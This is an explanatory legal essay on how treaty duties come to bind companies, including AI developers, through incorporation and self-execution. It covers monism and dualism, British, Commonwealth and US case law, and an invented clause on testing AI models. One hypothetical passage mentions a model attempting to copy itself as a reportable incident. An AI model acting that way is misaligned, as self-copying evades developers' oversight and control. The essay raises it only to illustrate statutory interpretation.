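# How treaty duties come to bind companies: monism, dualism, self-executing treaties and AI developers

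## Why a treaty binds states first and companies later

A treaty is a written agreement between states, or between states and bodies such as the European Union, that is binding under international law. Governments use treaties to set common rules on trade, weapons, pollution and, since 2024, artificial intelligence. These treaties are often meant to change the conduct of private firms, such as those that ship waste, sell cigarettes or train AI models. But firms do not sign the treaties, and in most cases the duty falls only on the state, which then has to make its firms behave as the treaty requires, usually by passing a law. Whether a state needs such a law, and what the law has to contain, depends largely on its constitution.

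The general rules on treaties come from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under Article 26, "Every treaty in force is binding upon the parties to it", and the parties must perform it in good faith. Lawyers call this rule *pacta sunt servanda*, Latin for "agreements must be kept". The parties are the states that have accepted the treaty, and a company cannot become a party.

States are still the main subjects of international law, but it also applies to private persons in some areas. Human rights treaties give rights to individuals, and international criminal courts have convicted people of war crimes. Beenakker (2018), in *The implementation of international law in the national legal order*, treats these as real changes since 1945 and finds some evidence that businesses have a responsibility to respect human rights. However, the International Criminal Court tries only natural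 persons, so a company itself cannot stand trial there.

### Signature, ratification and entry into force

Signing a treaty shows that a government accepts the text and intends to join. For most treaties with many parties, signing does not yet oblige the state to carry out the treaty. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention only requires the state not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to join. A state that signed a treaty on safety tests for AI models could probably go years without requiring anything of its developers (the companies that train or release the models) and not breach this duty.

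Ratification is the state's final consent to a treaty. The government often needs a vote in parliament before it can ratify. Some agreements bind the state on signature alone.

A treaty may not bind a state as soon as that state ratifies it, because many treaties enter into force only after a minimum number of ratifications. The Vienna Convention itself needed 35. States concluded it on 23 May 1969, and it entered into force more than ten years later, on 27 January 1980, according to the United Nations' text of the convention.

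Once a treaty is in force, Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties says that a state "may not invoke the provisions of its internal law as justification" for failing to perform it. Suppose a government ratifies a treaty on AI safety tests, and its parliament then votes down the bill that would have required developers to run them. Once the treaty is in force, the state is in breach, and it cannot defend itself by saying that its constitution left the matter to parliament. A developer that releases an untested model breaks no law, because the bill failed and Article 27 gives no duty to anyone but the state.

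Under the narrow exception in Article 46, a state can escape a treaty only if its consent manifestly violated a fundamentally important rule of its own law on who may conclude treaties. The exception might apply if a president ratified a treaty without a vote that the constitution plainly requires, but not merely because parliament dislikes the result. If an envoy exceeds instructions, Article 47 lets the state rely on the restriction only if it told the other negotiating states about it beforehand.

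The Permanent Court of International Justice, the interwar world court, held in 1926 that national laws are merely facts from the standpoint of international law. Its successor, the International Court of Justice, affirmed in 1988 that international law prevails over domestic law. That supremacy applies between states. An international court can declare a breach, but the offending statute normally stays valid at home until the state repeals it. On the traditional view, which Beenakker reports as still dominant, only the result matters, and each state may choose whether its legislature, executive or courts achieve it.

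### Domestic validity and direct applicability

If a regulator tried to fine a developer under a treaty alone, a judge would have to decide whether the treaty counts as law inside the country (domestic validity) and whether a court or agency can decide a case on the particular provision without a statute (direct applicability). European courts often call direct applicability "direct effect". American lawyers speak of a "self-executing" treaty, and the Supreme Court's decision in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) is the leading modern case.

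Take an invented clause:

> Each Party shall take appropriate measures to ensure that developers test AI models for dangerous capabilities before release.

In a country whose constitution turns ratified treaties into law, the clause is valid law from the day it binds the state, but the regulator still loses. The clause is addressed to "each Party", meaning the state, and does not specify which capabilities count as dangerous, which tests are sufficient, who checks them or what happens to a firm that runs none. The words "appropriate measures" leave those choices to the government, and a judge who imposed a fine would be making them in its place. A fine would also conflict with the legality principle, which requires penalties and serious burdens on private persons to have a clear basis in law. In the United Kingdom the case would end sooner, because a treaty is not domestic law there until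 Parliament has passed an act.

Article 8 of the World Health Organization's tobacco convention is a real example of this type of clause. It requires each party to adopt effective measures against smoke in indoor workplaces, public transport and indoor public places. Beenakker concludes that this wording almost certainly calls for national measures. By contrast, a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations if the attack may release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses. An army or a court can apply that ban as it stands, provided the treaty counts as law in the country.

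The two gaps need different remedies, though one statute can provide both. An act of incorporation makes the treaty part of domestic law without adding to its content, and is necessary because of the national constitution. The treaty itself requires an act of implementation, which supplies the missing content. Incorporating the testing clause without implementing it would place no new duty on the developer.

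The third question is a treaty's rank, which matters when the treaty conflicts with a statute. The French constitution ranks treaties above statutes, while in Germany the two have equal rank.

Courts vary greatly in how readily they apply treaties directly. *The Duality of Direct Effect of International Law*, an article on the doctrine outside the European Union, calls the practice "exceedingly heterogeneous". It also describes direct effect as a sword with which courts can protect individuals. A regulator who wants to fine a developer would instead be using direct effect against a private party, where the legality principle restricts its use most.

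### Monism and dualism as theories

The words "dualism" and "monism" began as names for two theories about what international law is. In 1899 the German jurist Heinrich Triepel argued that national law comes from the will of one state, while international law comes from the common will of several. He held that national law governs relations among people and between people and their state, while international law governs relations between equal states. In his view, individuals are only objects of international law, so any right or duty they acquire is strictly domestic. The Italian jurist Dionisio Anzilotti also separated the two, arguing that international rules bind because agreements must be kept and national rules bind because people must obey the legislator. For a dualist, a treaty becomes national law only when the state makes it so. Strictly speaking, a treaty and a statute cannot conflict,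 since each is law only within its own legal order.

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen held that there is a single legal order, with international law at the top. International law treats whatever authority effectively governs a territory as its legitimate government, and Kelsen derived the validity of that government's laws from this principle. The differences that impressed Triepel were, for Kelsen, differences of degree: states could always agree by treaty to set up an international legislature. This is monism in its most influential form. (Another version put national law on top.)

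Monism and dualism differ less in their effect on a company than the debate between them suggests. Kelsen, a monist, regarded international norms as often "incomplete" and thought international law leaves national law to determine which individuals must act. A follower of Kelsen would call the testing clause valid law but would still expect the state to decide which firms must run which tests.

Beenakker judges that international law today looks more like the dualist picture, mainly because treaties and statutes still come from separate sources. Triepel's claim about subject matter is less accurate now that treaties cover health, labour and the environment. Some international bodies can also make rules without a new treaty. The International Civil Aviation Organization, for example, adopts technical standards by a two-thirds majority. But those standards bind its member states, so they still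 reach airlines through national law. None of this refutes Kelsen, who never denied that the two kinds of law differ.

### Monist and dualist as labels for constitutions

Lawyers also use "monism" and "dualism" in a narrower sense, to describe what a country does with a treaty after ratifying it. International law leaves that choice to each state, and a country can be "monist" in this sense even if its lawyers have no view on Kelsen's theory.

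*International Law in National Legal Systems* (Verdier and Versteeg, 2015, *American Journal of International Law*) provides the broadest evidence on these choices. It codes the rules of 101 countries from 1815 to 2013, covering how each country makes treaties, what status treaties have in domestic law, and how the country receives customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise from what states do and accept as law. Thirty percent of the countries fell short of the paper's threshold for "fully democratic".

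Verdier and Versteeg mostly avoid the labels "monist" and "dualist". When they do use them, "monist" means that a treaty has direct effect once ratified, without further action by the legislature, even if the legislature had to approve it first. "Dualist" means that the legislature must act to bring a ratified treaty into domestic law.

In the data, countries have become more likely to give treaties direct effect and to rank them above domestic law. They have also steadily widened the categories of treaty that need the legislature's approval before ratification. Requiring prior approval is almost uncorrelated with democracy (0.06).

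Even where this coding records that treaties take direct effect on ratification, courts may not apply every clause. Many countries, including countries with weak courts, distinguish self-executing treaties from the rest. Verdier and Versteeg found that this distinction was recognised in 16 of 22 countries whose judges a human rights dataset rated "not independent" in 2011.

Countries' choices about treaty law owe more to history than to design. *The Global Evolution of Foreign Relations Law* (Cope, Verdier and Versteeg, 2021) widened the data to 108 countries and found that legal origins and colonial legacies account for most of these choices. A few Western European models spread through empires and usually outlived them. One of these models, now nearly two centuries old, bears directly on private firms because it requires parliament's approval for treaties that burden private persons. Belgium's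 constitution of 1831 required that approval for treaties that might burden the state or "individually bind the Belgians", and Prussia, Spain and others adopted similar wording.

The labels "monist" and "dualist" fit many countries badly, partly because a country may treat different kinds of international law differently. The United Kingdom is the textbook dualist state for treaties, yet customary international law enters British law automatically. Germany is even harder to classify. Beenakker finds a monist stance in its constitution's article on general rules of international law, while Cope and colleagues note that lawyers came to read the same constitution as dualist for treaties.

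Even a treaty that applies directly may need legislation if it ranks below statutes. Argentina's Supreme Court held in the nineteenth century that treaties applied directly but ranked below federal statutes. Congress therefore had to legislate whenever a treaty contradicted a statute, and this remained the law until 1963. Constitutions do not always specify the domestic status of treaties. China's 1954 constitution did not do so explicitly, and the view that treaties have direct effect there prevailed only later.

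Sharma and Angra (2023), in *Beyond the Monist-Dualist Dichotomy*, point to the gap between constitutional text and practice and propose a spectrum instead of two categories. That is an improvement, but a single scale still combines validity, rank and direct applicability, which a developer's lawyer would do better to consider separately.

### The steps from text to company duty

The full passage usually has seven steps.

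| Step | Who acts | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Government | The state must not defeat the treaty's purpose |
| Legislative approval | Parliament or one chamber | The government may ratify |
| Ratification | Head of state or government | The state gives its final consent |
| Entry into force | Nobody, once the treaty's conditions are met | The state owes performance to the other parties |
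| Implementing statute | Legislature | Firms acquire duties, and agencies acquire powers and penalties |
| Regulations | Ministry or agency | Firms learn the thresholds, test methods and deadlines |
| Enforcement | Agency, prosecutors, courts | A particular firm faces an inspection, an order or a fine |

Legislative approval of a treaty is easily confused with the statute that implements it, because parliament votes on both. The approval vote decides whether the state may join the treaty. It need not set any rules for companies, and its form varies. Since 2010, the British government has had to lay most treaties before Parliament. It cannot ratify a treaty while a House of Commons vote against ratification stands, but it needs no vote in favour. Cope and colleagues count this as binding approval but call it a borderline case. Governments can sometimes avoid the vote by concluding executive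 agreements without parliament, but Verdier and Versteeg report in *Separation of Powers, Treaty-Making, and Treaty Withdrawal* that most countries tightly limit this practice.

The order can also be reversed. Article 27 puts a state in breach if its law is not ready, so a cautious government may have parliament pass the statute before ratifying the treaty. A developer in that country can then owe the duty, and be fined for ignoring it, before the treaty binds any state.

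## Why dualist parliaments must legislate before a treaty binds companies

Britain usually takes the cautious course of passing its statute before it ratifies a treaty. It needs the statute because ministers make treaties under the royal prerogative, which is what remains of the powers that monarchs once exercised without Parliament. Ministers can sign and ratify without a statute, so if a treaty then became law at home, they could put a duty on a company simply by agreeing it with a foreign government, and Parliament would lose control over part of the law. Canada, Australia and India inherited this arrangement, though they differ on which legislature has to act.

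### How the courts arrived at the rule

In *The Parlement Belge* (1879), Sir Robert Phillimore held that the Crown could make a postal convention with Belgium but could not use it to take away a statutory right to sue. A Belgian mail steamer had hit the steam tug *Daring* at anchor in Dover Bay in 1878, and the tug's owners sued. The Attorney General objected that the court could not hear the case, partly because the convention, made in 1876, gave these mail ships the status of warships in British ports, and nobody can sue a foreign warship. But Parliament had never confirmed the convention, and two statutes gave the owners a right to sue over the collision. Phillimore reasoned that if the Crown could remove that right by convention, it could shelter any number of foreign merchant ships in the same way. Belgium's complaint about the broken promise was a matter for diplomacy and compensation.

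The Court of Appeal reversed the decision because the ship belonged to a foreign sovereign, but a digest of the appeal still lists the principle that an unincorporated treaty cannot change the law of the land. In *Walker v Baird* (1892), the owner of a lobster factory in Newfoundland sued a British naval officer who had taken it over to carry out an agreement with France. The Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for the colonies, found for the owner. A summary of the case gives the general rule that the Crown cannot make its subjects obey a treaty without legislation. That broad reading prevailed, but *Responsible government in the Dominions*, an early work on colonial constitutions, gives a narrower one, in which the officer could not defend himself by calling the seizure an act of state and the judges declined to say whether the treaty justified it.

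In the Labour Conventions case of 1937, which the Privy Council heard on appeal from Canada, Lord Atkin held that making a treaty is an act of the executive, but that the legislature must act if performing the treaty requires a change in domestic law. Canada had ratified three conventions of the International Labour Organization, on working hours, weekly rest and minimum wages, after both houses of its parliament approved them. Moltke (1937) explains in *Verteilung der gesetzgeberischen Zuständigkeit zwischen Dominion und Provinzen in Canada* that even this approval did not change the law. Lord Atkin accepted that a parliament may refuse to perform a treaty and so leave the state in default.

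Half a century later the rule stopped a group of companies from recovering large debts. The International Tin Council, which 23 states and the European Economic Community ran under a treaty, traded tin from London to steady its price. In October 1985 it announced that it could not pay its debts. Banks and metal brokers sued the member states, one broker for about £16 million. They argued, among other things, that international law makes the members of such an organisation liable for its debts. The House of Lords (1989) dismissed every claim. It held that the creditors had contracted with the council alone, because a 1972 order made under an act of Parliament had given the council the legal capacities of a company. British courts could not enforce any further liability the states might have under a treaty or international law. Lord Griffiths agreed with regret, because he thought the creditors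 had suffered a grave injustice, and he told them to seek a remedy through diplomacy.

Later courts most often quote Lord Oliver's statement in that case that a treaty is "not part of English law unless and until it has been incorporated" by legislation. He added that individuals can neither gain rights from an unincorporated treaty nor be bound by it.

The UK Supreme Court applied the same reasoning in *Miller* in 2017. After the Brexit referendum, ministers planned to use the prerogative to give notice of withdrawal from the European Union. EU law had entered British law through the European Communities Act 1972, so leaving would remove rights that people could enforce in British courts. The judges held by eight votes to three, as Fairclough (2017) reported in *New Judgment*, that ministers needed an act of Parliament first. The court said that dualism "exists to protect Parliament not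 ministers" and that ministers can make and end treaties freely only because treaties don't change domestic law.

The judges in *Miller* also described a prerogative act that exposed people to punishment. When the Crown extended the country's territorial waters, broadcasting from ships in the added area became a crime. The Crown had changed the facts to which an existing offence applied, without creating a new offence. Ministers could expose an AI developer to punishment in this way only if Parliament had already passed a statute on AI whose scope depended on something that ministers control.

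Some scholars think Lord Oliver put the rule too broadly. Bjorge (2017), in *The Dualist System of the English Constitution and the Victorian Acquis*, asks whether Lord Oliver's statement is correct, and notes that the constitutional writer A. V. Dicey thought it "open to question" whether a treaty might sometimes override the law. Dicey relied on *The Parlement Belge*, where Phillimore accepted that some treaties take effect without Parliament. Phillimore's example was the Declaration of Paris of 1856, by which the Crown gave up certain rights in naval war, but he allowed this because the declaration did not affect private rights. A duty to test AI models before release would take away a freedom that developers now have, so it would need a statute under Phillimore's reasoning as well as Lord Oliver's.

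### What happens in Parliament

A British treaty goes through two parliamentary processes. One concerns ratification, and it grew out of a nineteenth-century habit of showing treaties to both Houses for 21 days. A junior minister, Arthur Ponsonby, promised in 1924 that governments would keep to it. The *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* turned the promise into law:

1. A minister publishes the treaty and lays a copy before Parliament, with a memorandum that explains its provisions and the reasons for ratifying.
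2. A period of 21 sitting days begins on the next sitting day. Only days on which both Houses sit count, so at four days a week the period lasts more than five weeks, and a recess makes it longer. The minister can extend it, more than once, by up to 21 sitting days each time.
3. If neither House votes against ratification in that period, the government may ratify.
4. If only the Lords vote against, the minister may still ratify after laying a statement of reasons. If the Commons vote against, the statement starts another 21 sitting days, in which the Commons can vote again. They can repeat this as often as the minister tries.

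Ministers can skip the procedure in exceptional cases, provided neither House has already voted against the treaty. Some tax treaties are exempt, as are decisions and rules that a body makes under an existing treaty, unless they amend that treaty. If an AI treaty set up a committee to issue technical rules, ministers might not have to lay those rules before Parliament, though the rules could not bind a British firm without a basis in statute.

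A PoliticsHome article, *Our Parliament has little influence over UK treaties*, calls the UK an international outlier because its legislature has so little say over ratification. Parliament has much more power over the law that firms have to obey, because ministers need a majority in favour to change it.

The implementing bill, unlike the treaty, goes through the ordinary stages of legislation in both Houses, and members can amend it. Parliament had added a further requirement for the Brexit withdrawal agreement, and *Parliamentary consent to treaty ratifications* set out the sequence: a Commons vote to approve the deal, then the implementing bill, then the 21-day procedure.

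The 2010 act does not require ministers to have the implementing law ready before they ratify a treaty, though they normally wait for it to avoid a breach. The Centre for International Law's *Compilation State United Kingdom* (2012) notes that some British practices on ratifying and implementing treaties are constitutional conventions, which politicians treat as binding but courts do not enforce. The practice of waiting also depends on judging honestly whether existing law already meets the treaty's requirements, which Britain got wrong for years on foreign bribery.

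A government with a Commons majority can usually get its bill passed. Cheffins, in *The Negotiations, Ratifications, and Implementation of Treaties in Canada and Australia*, thought only the most extraordinary circumstances would lead the British Parliament to refuse. The delay comes from drafting, consultation and competition for parliamentary time, all of which can start before the treaty is in force.

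### What a statute adds: the Chemical Weapons Act 1996

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons and also covers ordinary industry, because many chemicals with peaceful uses can serve as weapons or ingredients for them. Its Article VII requires each state to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing what the convention forbids states to do, and to pass criminal laws for the purpose. The convention itself contains no penalty that a British court could have imposed on a British chemical firm in 1993.

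Parliament supplied the missing parts in the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*.

| Sections | What they add to the treaty |
|---|---|
| 2–3 | A crime of using, making, possessing or transferring chemical weapons, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. It covers acts abroad by British nationals and companies |
| 4–18 | Government powers to enter premises, destroy suspicious objects and order the destruction or alteration of production plants, with rules on compensation |
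| 19–20 | A ban on producing, possessing or using the most dangerous chemicals without a licence |
| 21–23 | Government powers to find out who holds relevant information and to demand it |
| 24–28 | Rights of entry for international inspectors, and offences for those who obstruct them |
| 29–30 | Search powers for investigators, and forfeiture after a conviction |

Several of these provisions cover matters that the convention left to national law. Without section 25, the owner of a private factory in England could lawfully turn away foreign inspectors, even though their governments and Britain's had agreed to let them in. Licensing needs an authority that can grant or refuse licences, and firms need to know what happens if they operate without one.

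A dualist state's legislation can bind companies before the treaty binds any state. Parliament passed the Chemical Weapons Act in April 1996, and Britain ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention that May. The *Chemical Weapons (Notification) Regulations 1996*, which required firms handling certain chemicals to identify themselves to the government, took effect on 1 November, almost six months before the convention entered into force on 29 April 1997.

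Officials still contact about 350 organisations a year for the information the act requires, according to the *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. The national authority turns the answers into declarations for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague and arranges that body's inspections of British sites, as the government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance* describes.

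An act to implement the invented clause on testing AI models would need similar parts, but its drafters would have less to work from. The chemical convention came with schedules of named substances and detailed rules on inspection, much of which Parliament could adopt. For the testing clause, Parliament would have to write its own list of dangerous capabilities and its own test methods, or give a minister or regulator the power to do so.

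### When the national parliament is the wrong one

In a federation, a treaty can bind the whole country on a subject that the national parliament has no power to regulate. This was the main dispute in the Labour Conventions case. In 1935, Canada's federal parliament passed three acts to carry out the conventions on hours, rest and wages. After an election, the new government asked the courts whether the acts were valid. The Supreme Court split three to three.

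Canada's constitution gave the provinces exclusive power over "property and civil rights", which courts had long held to include terms of employment. The federal government relied on section 132, which let the federal parliament perform treaties between the British Empire and foreign countries. Lord Atkin replied that Canada had made these promises in its own name, as a country with a new international status, and that section 132 did not cover them. He also rejected the argument that a wider power to make treaties must bring a wider power to legislate, because the federal government could not gain legislative authority "merely by making promises to foreign countries". All three acts were therefore invalid, but Canada remained bound by the conventions.

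The decision still governs how Canada joins treaties. According to Barnett's *Canada's Approach to the Treaty-Making Process* (2008, revised 2021), the federal government shows each treaty to the House of Commons for 21 sitting days as a courtesy, and a vote there has no legal force. Before ratifying, the government must make sure that Canadian law can carry out the treaty's terms. Where those terms touch provincial law, its policy is to wait until every province and territory concerned supports ratification. Some treaties also include a "federal state clause", which The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Treaty-Making Power* describes as a way for Canada to join a convention despite the division of powers between the federal and provincial governments.

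Which legislature could bind a Canadian AI developer would depend on how the courts classified the rules. Consumer contracts and most workplaces are largely provincial matters. The federal parliament could try to justify a law on testing dangerous models under its power over criminal law or its power over matters of national concern. The Supreme Court accepted the national concern power as the basis for a national carbon price in 2021. An AI treaty might help show that the problem was national in scale, but it would not give the federal parliament a power it lacked.

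Australia's federal parliament has power over "external affairs", but for decades governments similarly assumed that this power did not extend to subjects belonging to the states. Cheffins reports that Australia had ratified only 20 of 103 international labour conventions by 1954. The High Court had already taken a broader view in *R v Burgess* (1936), a case about Goya Henry, a pilot who flew without a licence inside a single state. It held that the external affairs power could support federal rules on such flights because Australia had joined a convention on air navigation. Henry still won, because the government's regulations departed too far from the convention for the power to cover them.

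In the Tasmanian Dam case of 1983, Australia's High Court held by four votes to three that the federal parliament can use its external affairs power to carry out a treaty obligation, even on a subject that otherwise belongs to the states. Tasmania's public electricity company had wanted to dam a river in an area on the World Heritage List, and the federal parliament had passed a law to stop it. A later case required such a law to be reasonably capable of being seen as appropriate and adapted to performing the treaty obligation. A developer might therefore challenge federal AI rules that went well beyond the treaty they relied on, but the challenge would often fail because the federal parliament also has a broad power to regulate trading corporations.

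Article 253 of India's constitution lets the national parliament make any law for the whole country to implement a treaty or a decision taken at an international conference, even on subjects normally reserved to the states. India used this power for its air pollution act of 1981 and its environment protection act of 1986, which bind factories and refer to the 1972 United Nations conference in Stockholm, although that conference produced a declaration rather than a treaty. Article 253 avoids the problem in Canada, where the federal parliament cannot implement treaties on provincial subjects, but India is still dualist. Its Supreme Court held in 1969 that the government needs legislation if carrying out an agreement restricts people's rights or alters the law.

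### What a treaty can do before anyone implements it

Judges in dualist countries presume that a legislature did not mean to break the state's international promises. If a statute can bear two meanings, they therefore prefer the one that fits the treaty, even if no statute has incorporated that treaty. In the Tin Council case, Lord Oliver accepted this use of a treaty where Parliament had passed a statute to carry it out and the statute's wording was obscure. Lord Templeman said that a court may use an unincorporated treaty to resolve an ambiguity but not to contradict clear words. He found no ambiguity in the 1972 order, so the tin treaty could not help the creditors.

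A ratified treaty can still affect a firm slightly if a court uses it to interpret a statute. Suppose a statute already requires developers to report a "serious incident" without defining the phrase, while a treaty the country has ratified defines it to include attempts by a model to copy itself. A court might adopt the treaty's definition, and a developer that had not reported such an attempt would then have breached its duty to report, although that duty would come from the statute. If the penalty were criminal, the court would also hesitate to resolve a real doubt against the accused.

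Australia's High Court went further in *Teoh* (1995). Ah Hin Teoh, a Malaysian citizen with children in Australia, faced deportation after drug convictions. Australia had ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child but had not made it part of domestic law. The majority held that ratification created a "legitimate expectation" that officials would treat the children's interests as a primary consideration, as the convention requires. An official who meant to do otherwise had to warn the family and hear their case first, but could still order the deportation.

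Ministers quickly announced that ratifying a treaty should create no such expectation, but several bills to that effect lapsed in the federal parliament. The High Court did more to weaken the ruling. In *Lam* (2003) four of its judges criticised the reasoning in *Teoh*, and in a 2015 case the court moved away from legitimate expectation as a test of fair procedure. It has not formally overruled *Teoh*, but relying on the ruling in court would be unwise.

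British courts were always more reluctant to give effect to treaties that Parliament had not incorporated. In *Brind* (1991), the House of Lords held that ministers using a broad statutory power did not have to follow the European Convention on Human Rights, which Parliament had not yet incorporated. Some judges later suggested that human rights treaties might deserve special treatment. The UK Supreme Court rejected that idea in 2021, in a challenge to limits on child benefits, and returned to the rule in the Tin Council case.

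Even on its widest reading, *Teoh* concerned what officials owe to people. A developer could perhaps have used it to demand a hearing before a regulator departed from an AI treaty, but the regulator could not have used it to fine the developer, because a private company makes no official decisions and the state's ratification was not a promise by the company. Firms can take on treaty standards by contract, and Lord Oliver noted that courts will then interpret the treaty to decide what the parties owe each other. A cloud provider might insist on such a term from a developer, but the developer would owe that duty only to the provider.

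The hardest case for this view is the Indian Supreme Court's decision in *Vishaka* (1997). To fill a gap in the law on sexual harassment at work, the court issued guidelines that bound public and private employers until parliament legislated in 2013. The guidelines drew on the United Nations convention on discrimination against women, which India had ratified but not enacted. For sixteen years, Indian companies therefore had duties whose content came partly from an unimplemented treaty. Those duties had legal force because of the constitution's guarantees of equality and dignity and the court's power to enforce them. Judges would have much less basis for issuing similar guidelines under a treaty on testing AI models, unless they could first tie the lack of testing to a fundamental right.

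## Which treaties American courts apply without an act of Congress

The United States inherited the British rule but changed it. The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, makes federal statutes and "all Treaties" part of the supreme law of the land and requires the judges of every state to follow them. An American court can therefore apply some treaties, called self-executing treaties, against a company even if Congress has passed no statute.

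The framers wanted to stop states from breaking the country's treaties. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, the Articles of Confederation had provided no means of enforcing treaties against conflicting state laws. *Ware v. Hylton* (1796) was an early test of the new rule. During the Revolutionary War, Virginia had let its citizens pay their debts to British merchants into a state fund instead. The peace treaty of 1783 then promised creditors on both sides that they would meet no legal obstacle to recovering their debts. Congress had passed no statute to carry out that promise, but the Supreme Court held the Virginia law invalid, and the debtor still had to pay the merchant. Justice James Iredell explained in a separate opinion that Britain would have needed an act of Parliament to get this result, while the United States no longer needed an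 act of Congress.

### The exception in Foster and Percheman

Chief Justice John Marshall made an exception in *Foster v. Neilson* (1829). Spain had ceded Florida in an 1819 treaty, which provided that earlier Spanish land grants "shall be ratified and confirmed". Two men claimed land under such a grant. Marshall accepted that an American court must treat a treaty like a statute whenever the treaty "operates of itself without the aid of any legislative provision". But he read "shall be ratified" as a promise that Congress would confirm the grants later, so courts could not enforce the provision until Congress did so.

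Four years later, in *United States v. Percheman* (1833), another claimant relied on the same article. This time the Court saw the equally authentic Spanish text, which read more like "shall remain ratified and confirmed". Marshall now held that the treaty itself had confirmed the grants. The Court kept the exception but withdrew its only application of it.

For more than a century afterwards, private litigants often won cases by relying on a treaty alone. Hathaway, McElroy and Solow, in *International Law at a Crossroads*, count at least 22 Supreme Court cases between 1790 and 1947 in which private litigants could sue to enforce treaty rights. Judges already knew these rights from the common law, such as the right to collect a debt, inherit property or carry on a trade.

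Courts became warier of enforcing treaties after the Second World War, when governments began to write treaties on human rights. Opponents feared that these treaties would be used against racial segregation in the South, and in the 1950s a constitutional amendment to limit the domestic effect of treaties failed in Congress by a single vote. Judges kept enforcing commercial treaties but hesitated to enforce those on human rights.

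### Medellín v. Texas

José Ernesto Medellín, the prisoner in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), was a Mexican citizen who had lived in the United States since early childhood. He was on death row in Texas for the murder of two teenage girls in Houston in 1993. The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations required the police to tell him that he could have the Mexican consulate informed of his arrest, but they did not. He first complained of this after his trial and appeal, and the Texas courts held that he was too late under state rules.

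Mexico took the matter to the International Court of Justice, which held in its 2004 *Avena* judgment that the United States had violated the convention in the cases of 51 named Mexicans, including Medellín. The United States owed each of them "review and reconsideration" of the conviction and sentence, regardless of state rules on late claims, though it could choose the means. In February 2005 President George W. Bush issued a memorandum stating that the United States would comply by having state courts give effect to the judgment. The following month his government withdrew from the Optional Protocol, the separate treaty that had given the international court jurisdiction. Texas still refused to reopen Medellín's case.

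The Supreme Court ruled for Texas by six votes to three. All nine justices agreed that the United States had a duty under international law to comply with *Avena*. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for five of them, held that the duty was not also federal law that a Texas court had to apply. The duty came from Article 94 of the United Nations Charter, under which each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions in cases to which it is a party. Roberts read those words as a commitment by governments to act later through their political branches, and noted that Article 94 does not provide that the United States "shall" or "must" comply. The Bush administration had argued for the same reading.

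Roberts found support in the remedy that the UN Charter provides. If a state ignores a judgment, the other state can go to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. That veto would have been useless if the judgment had automatically become American law, and Roberts did not believe that the president and Senate had accepted that in 1945. He also noted that no one had identified another country whose courts treated such judgments as binding.

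The second part of the decision concerned the memorandum, which the administration defended by arguing that the treaties implicitly authorised the president to carry out the judgment. Roberts replied that the Senate approves a non-self-executing treaty on the understanding that it will have no domestic force by itself, so a president who then gives it that force acts against that understanding. Under the Constitution, a treaty duty can become domestic law in two ways: the president can make a self-executing treaty with the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, or Congress can pass an implementing statute. Presidents also have a long-standing power to settle certain international claims by executive agreement, but Roberts held that it did not extend to making state courts reopen criminal cases.

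The same reasoning would apply to AI developers. If the Senate approved a non-self-executing treaty on model testing, the treaty alone would not allow a president to order companies to run the tests. The president would also need authority from a statute or another constitutional power.

#### Stevens and Breyer

Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but thought the case was closer than Roberts did. He compared the Charter's phrase "undertakes to comply" with clearer wording in other treaties. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which the United States has not ratified, decisions of a seabed chamber are enforceable in the same way as those of a country's highest court. Governments that joined a 1951 plant protection convention, by contrast, undertook to adopt the necessary legislation. Stevens placed the Charter between the two and read it as a promise of further steps.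 He also urged Texas to comply voluntarily, because a hearing would burden it little. Oklahoma's governor had already commuted the death sentence of another man named in *Avena*.

Justice Stephen Breyer and two colleagues dissented. He thought it pointless to search a treaty for words about self-execution, because negotiators from dozens of countries have no reason to specify how each country will give the treaty domestic effect. Britain almost always passes a statute, while the Netherlands can incorporate many treaties directly. Breyer listed 29 cases in which the Court had held or assumed that a treaty provision was self-executing, and few if any of those provisions had clear language about self-execution.

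Breyer would have asked more practical questions, including whether the provision deals with ordinary private rights, such as property or compensation for injury, and whether it sets definite standards that a judge can readily apply. He would also have asked whether the court would have to invent a new kind of lawsuit or come into conflict with Congress or the president. Roberts called the dissent's reasons a "grab bag" and objected that senators would never be sure what they were voting for. The invented testing clause would probably fail Breyer's test as well as Roberts's, because it sets no definite standard.

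#### The bills that failed

Texas executed Medellín in August 2008. Members of the House of Representatives had introduced a bill that summer to give the *Avena* prisoners a hearing, but it did not pass. Hathaway and colleagues describe a later Senate bill, the Consular Notification Compliance Act, which would have given people already on death row a year to seek review. In July 2011 the Obama administration asked the Supreme Court to delay the execution of Humberto Leal, another of the 51 *Avena* prisoners, so that Congress could consider that bill. The Court refused by five votes to four, because it would not delay an execution for a law that Congress might never pass. Texas executed Leal the same day, and Congress never passed the bill.

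Presidents of both parties had wanted to comply with *Avena*. But it was up to Texas to take the steps that international law required, and neither president could compel the state to do so without a statute.

### The test courts use now

Courts start with the text of the particular provision. They ask to whom it is addressed, meaning whether a judge can act on it at once or a government has to do something first. In the U.S. Court of Appeals' *Certain Underwriters at Lloyds, London v. 3131 Veterans Blvd LLC* (2025), Judge Gerard Lynch drew three signs of self-execution from *Medellín*:

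1. The provision is a directive to domestic courts.
2. It uses mandatory words such as "shall" or "must".
3. Its text, background and drafting history indicate that the president or Senate meant it to have immediate effect in court.

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, summarises the law similarly in section 310 of its *Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law* (2018). Under that section, courts consider whether a provision is precise and obligatory enough for judges to apply, and whether it was designed to take effect immediately or only after further measures. One treaty can contain both kinds of provision. Before *Medellín*, some appeals courts weighed as many as six factors, including whether the treaty could be enforced in other ways, and those factors can still matter as context.

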